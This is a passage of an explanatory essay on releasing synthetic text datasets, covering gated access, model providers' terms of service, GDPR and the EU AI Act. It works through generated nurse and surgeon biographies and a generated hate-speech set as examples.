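With the generated posts, the classifier found more hate but also flagged more harmless sentences. Sentences that reject hate, such as "I would never hurt any woman", were the most affected. But repeating human-written posts lowered accuracy on all three kinds of harmless sentence even more, so the errors don't necessarily come from GPT-2's biases. With 2,000 human-written posts and no generated ones, the classifier correctly classified only 22% of the sentences rejecting hate, so it evidently learned to rely on certain words from the real posts too.

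The results by group also don't necessarily show that generated data makes a classifier fairer. HateCheck covers seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. When Casula added generated posts to the 500 human-written ones, accuracy rose or stayed the same for every group, and the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy shrank from 12 points to between 6 and 11. However, HateCheck contains more hateful sentences than harmless ones, so a classifier can score better by flagging more posts, including harmless ones that mention a group.

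These classifiers were also trained on some real posts. A classifier trained only on a published replacement would have no real posts to learn from, so any skew in the generated ones could affect it more. Outsiders could count how often "woman" appears in the replacement's offensive posts, but only the developer, who has the originals, could tell whether GPT-2 had strengthened the association. Publishing a few word counts from the real posts would let others check this while revealing far less than the posts themselves.

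### Levels of access to a dataset

There are several options between keeping data private and letting everyone download it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to AI systems. The levels were designed for models, but most have a fairly close equivalent for datasets.

| Level | For a model | Equivalent for a dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Only the developer can use it | Only the developer can read it |
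| Staged | Access widens over time | The developer publishes a sample first and the rest later |
| Hosted | People use it on a website | People search and read the texts on a website |
| Cloud or API | Other programs send it requests | Other programs request counts or run tests on the developer's server |
| Downloadable | People can copy the weights, but some components stay private | People can copy the texts, but not the prompts or rejected samples |
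| Fully open | All components are public | Texts, labels, prompts, code and rejected samples are public |

A developer can restrict who gets hosted, API or downloadable access, but a release with such restrictions is by definition not fully open. For the recruiting site's dataset, users could learn through an API that 10% of the generated surgeons are women without seeing any biographies. This would protect private details better than a download, provided the counts aren't so narrow that they identify one person. But people who can only request counts have to know what to ask for, so they would probably not discover something like the stories about Inuit patients.

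Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that people may be unable to use something that has been released because they lack the money, equipment or technical skill, or because the documentation is poor. For instance, running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model with public weights, takes at least eight specialised processors that together cost about $200,000.

Text datasets are much easier to use. The recruiting site's 2,000 biographies would take up roughly one megabyte, and a person who can't program could read them in a spreadsheet. Even the Pile, a 1,346-gigabyte collection of training text, is relatively accessible to host, according to Solaiman and colleagues. Most synthetic datasets are small, which helps auditors but also lets anyone with a copy email it to someone else.

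### What a gate can enforce

If the data is available only on request, the developer can refuse applicants and keep a list of who has it. If the developer later finds a fault, such as a group of biographies with the wrong label, they can use the list to tell everyone who received the earlier version. They can also ask what people have used the data for, as Shieh and colleagues do.

The developer can't easily check whether applicants are truthful about their purpose. Keeping the data on its own server at least lets the developer see what people do and withdraw access from anyone who misuses it. Limiting how much each person can read slows copying but doesn't prevent it. If each account can view 50 biographies a day, 40 accounts can copy all 2,000 in one day.

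Once people can download the data, the developer loses most of this control. Solaiman calls gating unreliable for downloads because researchers often share files with colleagues, and the developer can't monitor this. Solaiman still considers a gate worthwhile, since it makes sharing harder. But its protection weakens as more people get access. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of passing the data to someone without permission, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is

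1 − 0.99ⁿ,

where n is the number of recipients. This is about 10% for 10 recipients and 63% for 100. OpenAI recognised the same trade-off when it chose partners for GPT-2, because each additional partner made a premature release more likely.

Leaks can also disrupt a staged release. Stability AI first let people use Stable Diffusion on a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

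A developer can open a gated dataset later, but can't fully withdraw one that people have already downloaded. Taking down the web page stops new downloads from that page, but doesn't remove existing copies or change classifiers already trained on the data. If the developer publishes a corrected version, some people will keep using the old one, especially if they got the data from a colleague and aren't on the developer's list.

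Releasing data only on request creates problems for legitimate users too. Someone has to answer requests for as long as the data are available, and if that person changes jobs or stops replying, the dataset may become unavailable in practice. The developer also decides who gets to look for faults. Solaiman similarly notes that organisations that control access to AI systems make critical decisions that concentrate power. In the recruiting site example, the developer could turn away a researcher who wants to check how the biographies portray women. An independent repository could handle the requests instead, so that the developer couldn't block an audit.

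## Deciding what to release and what to record

The company that runs the generator can restrict by contract whether a developer may publish the texts or the weights. Data-protection law limits what developers may do with texts that name real people. Under the EU's AI Act, some developers will also have to examine their training data for bias and document how they did it.

### What the model companies' terms allow

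Under OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025, business customers own the text they generate but may not use it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. The agreement makes an exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as the customer doesn't distribute them or make them commercially available to third parties. The recruiting site could therefore train its classifier on biographies from an OpenAI model and run it on its own servers, but the exception would no longer apply if the site published the weights.

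That might still be allowed, since the ban covers only competing models, and a classifier that distinguishes nurses from surgeons hardly competes with OpenAI. But OpenAI probably thinks some classifiers could compete with it, since the exception would otherwise serve little purpose. A hate-speech detector is riskier because OpenAI has its own moderation service.

The agreement has no comparable condition on publishing the generated text, although customers must also follow a separate Sharing and Publication Policy. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, also cover API customers against some intellectual-property claims over text they distribute. So a developer who used an OpenAI model takes less contractual risk by publishing the data than by publishing the weights. For hate speech, however, the ethical arguments favour publishing the weights over the data.

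The classifier exception also appears in OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older agreement, and in the version for US government customers. ConductAtlas' page *OpenAI Business Terms*, which tracks the agreement, lists a newer version dated 1 January 2026. An update generally doesn't apply to order forms signed before OpenAI announced it, so two customers can have different terms at the same time. The developer should check the clause in the version that applies to them and save a copy.

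Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also give customers ownership of their outputs and forbid training competing models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is stricter, as it requires prior authorisation to train any AI model on outputs, and the clause makes no exception for classifiers. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* lists the policy's effective date as 12 November 2026.

An earlier help page, Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, is harder to interpret. It lists sentiment analysis and content categorisation among the permitted uses, but also requires written permission to train models and prohibits using outputs as "training targets". In class-conditional generation, the classifier's target is the category the developer requested, whereas with pseudo-labels from Claude it would be Claude's output. Anthropic may not intend this distinction, so the developer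 should ask for written permission that covers both training and publication.

The Commercial Terms also forbid customers from supporting someone else's attempt to train a competing model. It is unclear whether publishing a dataset that a competitor later downloads would count as support. Releasing the dataset on the condition that it not be used to train competing models would at least make the developer's intention clear.

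Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibit developing models that compete with the service, but a narrow classifier probably wouldn't compete with it. Preview models can be more of a problem because Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* require customers to get written permission before disclosing generated output to any third party, though Google exempts a list of models on its business platform. Where this rule applies, even a gated release would need permission.

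A personal chatbot account is a poor source for a dataset. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* prohibit users from extracting output automatically or presenting it as human-written. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, a post on an intellectual-property blog, quotes a ban in Anthropic's consumer terms on training competing models. ConductAtlas' *Google Terms of Service* interprets Google's general terms as a ban on using AI-generated content to develop other machine-learning models.

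Developers can publish everything more easily if they use a generator whose weights are public. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allows developers to train other models on Llama's outputs, but if they distribute such a model, its name must begin with "Llama". Qwen2.5-0.5B is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such condition.

### Texts that name real people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable living person, even if the information is false. A generated biography that gives a real surgeon an invented degree can therefore be personal data. The case is less clear when an invented Dr Anna Schmidt shares a real person's name. The name alone may not identify anyone, but adding a matching hospital and speciality could.

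Publishing personal data requires a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. The developer must also take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate, which is hard to reconcile with publishing an invented degree. People can ask for corrections and, in many cases, deletion. After correcting or deleting data, the developer has to tell everyone who received it, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A gated release makes this easier because the developer has a list of recipients.

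The simplest solution is to replace the names before publishing. This makes the data less useful to auditors, who may want to know whether the generator gives some professions mostly English names. Substituting invented names with the same apparent gender and origin preserves most of that information.

If the prompts contain real biographies, researchers have duties before they generate any data. OpenAI's older Business Terms require customers who process personal data to give privacy notices, obtain any necessary consent and sign a data-processing agreement. *The Only Way is Ethics* (Ungless, Vitsakis et al., 2024) advises researchers to consider the people described in the data as well as those who wrote it. It also recommends letting people request removal, but not relying on such requests to protect them.

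### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act sets rules for the data used to develop high-risk AI systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, but not ordinary hate-speech moderation. The recruiting site's classifier might qualify for an exemption for narrow procedural tasks if it only sorted biographies into sections of a website. But that exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and predicting someone's profession from a biography may count as profiling.

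Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets rules for the data used to develop high-risk systems and makes no exception for generated text. Developers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Their procedures must also cover the data's origin, labelling, cleaning and gaps.

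The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A dataset in which 98% of the nurses are women would be hard to defend if the real figure is 80%. A developer who used equal shares of women in both professions would also depart from the real proportions, but to reduce a bias. The wording leaves room to defend that choice if the developer has recorded the reason.

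These duties were due to apply to recruitment systems from August 2026. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Publishing the weights under an open-source licence doesn't remove the duties if the developer puts the classifier on the market as a high-risk system.

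### Whether the developer may delete the dataset

A developer can document a dataset and then delete it. Annex IV of the AI Act requires a description of the training data, including its origin, scope and main characteristics, and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned it. The developer must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but the Act does not explicitly require the developer to keep the dataset itself for that long.

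However, Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities access to the training data when they need it for their work. It isn't clear how an authority would treat a developer who deleted the data before being asked for it, so the developer of a high-risk system takes a chance by deleting it, even if the documentation is thorough.

The GDPR favours deletion, since developers may keep personal data only as long as their purpose requires. They can usually satisfy both laws by removing the details that identify people and keeping the remaining text. The model company might not keep a spare copy. OpenAI, for instance, deletes a customer's content within 30 days after the agreement ends, unless the law requires otherwise or the customer has agreed otherwise in writing.

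For a classifier still in use, the better course is therefore to keep a restricted copy, even if the developer publishes none of it.

### What conference checklists ask

The question about misuse safeguards quoted earlier comes from the NeurIPS conference checklist and covers both data and models. According to the guidance, safeguards can include usage rules and restricted access, but many papers don't need any. Other questions cover whether researchers respected the licences and terms of the resources they used, and whether they documented any new dataset or model. The checklist doesn't require researchers to publish their data, but they should explain why if they withhold it.

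The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) has a checklist with more specific questions about text. Researchers report what they did to find names and offensive content in their data, and how they protected the people concerned. They also report the languages and demographic groups covered, the number of examples, and the terms for using and distributing the data. New datasets need a stated purpose compatible with the conditions on the original data. For example, researchers who received biographies for research only shouldn't offer rewritten versions for commercial use.

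Neither checklist has a specific question about how many generated texts the researchers rejected from each group. Someone could answer every question truthfully without mentioning a filter that removed 40% of the texts about female surgeons and 5% of those about male surgeons.

Published papers often leave out this kind of detail. *Disciplinary Practices in the Generation of Text Synthetic Data* (Alvarado Garcia, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 conference papers that describe how to generate synthetic text. About half mentioned diversity, but only one approached it from the needs of a specific group of users. Some reused existing datasets without considering their original purpose or biases, and the papers generally gave little detail about the effects of the researchers' decisions. The analysis selected papers partly by looking for "synthetic data" in the abstract, so its findings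 may not hold for papers that use other terms.

### What to record

Ungless and colleagues recommend a datasheet for every dataset, a document that includes the dataset's intended use and limitations. For synthetic data, the datasheet also has to explain how the texts were generated. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite advice from the United Nations University and the Alan Turing Institute to document methods, parameters, the origin of the data and limits on its use. The table lists what a useful record contains and how much of it the developer can publish while withholding the texts.

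| What to record | Why it matters | Can the developer publish it without the texts? |
|---|---|---|
| Generator, exact version, dates of use and terms accepted | Companies change their models and terms | Yes |
| Full prompts, including any real examples | Small changes in wording can shift the proportions | Usually, after removing private examples and instructions for writing abuse |
| Temperature, top-k, top-p and any random seeds | Settings can make rare groups rarer | Yes |
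| Source of the labels | A labelling model adds its own errors | Yes |
| Rejection rules, with texts generated and kept in each category and group | A low overall rejection rate can hide a large difference between groups | Yes |
| Audit results and the reference set | Readers can see the size of any skew and how uncertain it is | Yes, but not necessarily the reference texts |
| Synthetic share and origin of the human-written data | The human-written part may have its own biases and privacy risks | Yes |
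| Intended and unsuitable uses | Someone may otherwise use the data or the classifier for ranking applicants | Yes |
| Rejected texts | An auditor can check whether the filter was fair | Usually not |

Counts about invented people don't reveal anyone's private details, so the developer can publish even small ones. If the training set also contains human-written biographies, the developer should count those separately and combine small groups, because a count of one male nurse from a particular town could identify him.

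A developer who keeps the texts private can also publish a cryptographic hash of the dataset, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one character gives a different code. An auditor who later receives the dataset can calculate the code again and confirm that the file has not changed.

The record should explain decisions as well as settings. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to record why they chose one option over another and what they gave up. For the recruiting site, this could be a sentence explaining why it used equal shares of women instead of the real shares, and how many more errors that caused. The playbook also recommends naming specific harmful or inappropriate uses. "Do not use to rank job applicants" is more helpful than a general warning that the data may contain bias.

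Some data shouldn't be released even with good documentation. Ungless and colleagues advise against releasing low-quality data that others may reuse for evaluation. If the biographies are unsuitable as a test set, the developer should at least record that.

### The questions in order

The developer can then work through five questions:

1. Whom could the texts themselves hurt? If they abuse people, or contain private details that the developer can't remove, the developer should rule out open publication.
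2. Who would reuse them, and for what? Likely misuse favours withholding or a gate, while useful research favours some form of access.
3. Could someone generate much the same texts? If so, withholding them prevents less harm, and auditors can manage with the prompts unless people edited or filtered the texts heavily.
4. Do outsiders need the texts to check the classifier? They may not if they have the weights, good human-written tests and a detailed record.
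5. Do the contract and the law allow it? If not, the developer needs permission, a different generator or another form of release.

If the answer to the last question is no, the data can't be published, whatever the other answers are, so anyone who hopes to publish should read a generator's terms before choosing it. The question comes last because permission alone is not a reason to publish.

### The nurse and surgeon biographies

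The 2,000 biographies are unlikely to upset many readers. The main danger is that one describes a real person. The developer can reduce this risk by searching for names and replacing them. Students and researchers might reuse the texts to study bias. A company might also use them to train a hiring tool, whose training data would then have the same shortage of male nurses and female surgeons.

That company could generate a similar one from the prompts, so withholding this set wouldn't stop it for long. Outsiders need the texts to trace the cause of the gender skew, though not to detect it.

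Whether the developer can also publish the weights depends on which model generated the texts. With an OpenAI model, the developer could publish the texts but should ask OpenAI before publishing the weights. With Claude, they would need authorisation even to train the classifier. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, they could publish both the texts and the weights. If the site used the classifier to filter job applicants in the EU, Article 10 of the EU AI Act would also apply from December 2027.

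Given these answers, the default should be to publish the biographies openly, with the record and a prominent warning about the skew. Someone could still reasonably disagree, because the choice depends on how much publication helps people find faults and how much harm reuse would cause, and both are hard to estimate.

Suppose the classifier has a fault that the developer has missed. Let the harm from the site's own use be 1, and let k be the additional harm if other people train on the published texts. Let r be the chance that someone finds the fault while the texts are private, and q the chance if they are public. If finding the fault ends all the harm, publishing is better when

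(1 − q)(1 + k) < 1 − r.

With r = 30% and k = 0.25, publication has to raise the chance of finding the fault to more than 44%. If reuse would cause as much harm as the site (k = 1), the chance has to exceed 65%. Someone who expects many careless users and few auditors would therefore withhold the texts or restrict access to them. The actual thresholds are somewhat higher, because some people will keep using old copies after the developer corrects the fault. A clear warning lowers the thresholds by making careless reuse less likely.

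### A set of generated hate speech

Suppose a developer generates 20,000 messages, half of them hateful, to train a detector for a social network. The hateful ones could hurt people in the groups they target and the reviewers who have to read them. Other researchers could use the data to improve detectors, but a harasser could post the hateful messages as they are.

Individual messages are easy to regenerate, but a checked and sorted set is not, so withholding it would still slow a harasser down.

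Outsiders can learn a good deal about the detector without seeing the messages. If they have the weights, they can try it on tests such as HateCheck and on harmless posts written in different dialects. The developer can also publish how many messages target each group and how varied the insults are. This would show, for example, that only 50 of the messages target disabled people.

The contract with the model provider may prevent the project altogether. Anthropic forbids promoting hateful behaviour and deliberately bypassing its safeguards to get harmful outputs from a model without authorisation. Someone building a detector isn't trying to promote hatred, but they would need Anthropic's permission before using a jailbreak. With an OpenAI generator, publishing the detector's weights is the riskier step. Criminal law matters too, since Germany, for example, punishes distributing some material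 that incites hatred, though it exempts research.

The default here should be to publish the weights if the terms allow it, publish the record without the most sensitive parts of the prompts, and give the messages only to researchers who apply. Publishing the messages would add little for legitimate users, who can apply, and would remove the application requirement, which is the only obstacle for everyone else.

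People could reasonably choose a stricter or looser version of this. A developer who expects the messages to leak could withhold them and run outsiders' tests on its own server. A small research group may not have anyone who can keep handling applications for years, so it might give the messages to an independent repository or publish only the record. Someone who worries that harassers will use a downloaded copy of the detector to practise evading it could keep the weights private too, and offer a hosted version that limits the number of requests. Researchers who study a dialect that existing tests don't cover would probably object to that limit, because they may need thousands of requests to find out whether the detector flags harmless posts by the dialect's speakers.
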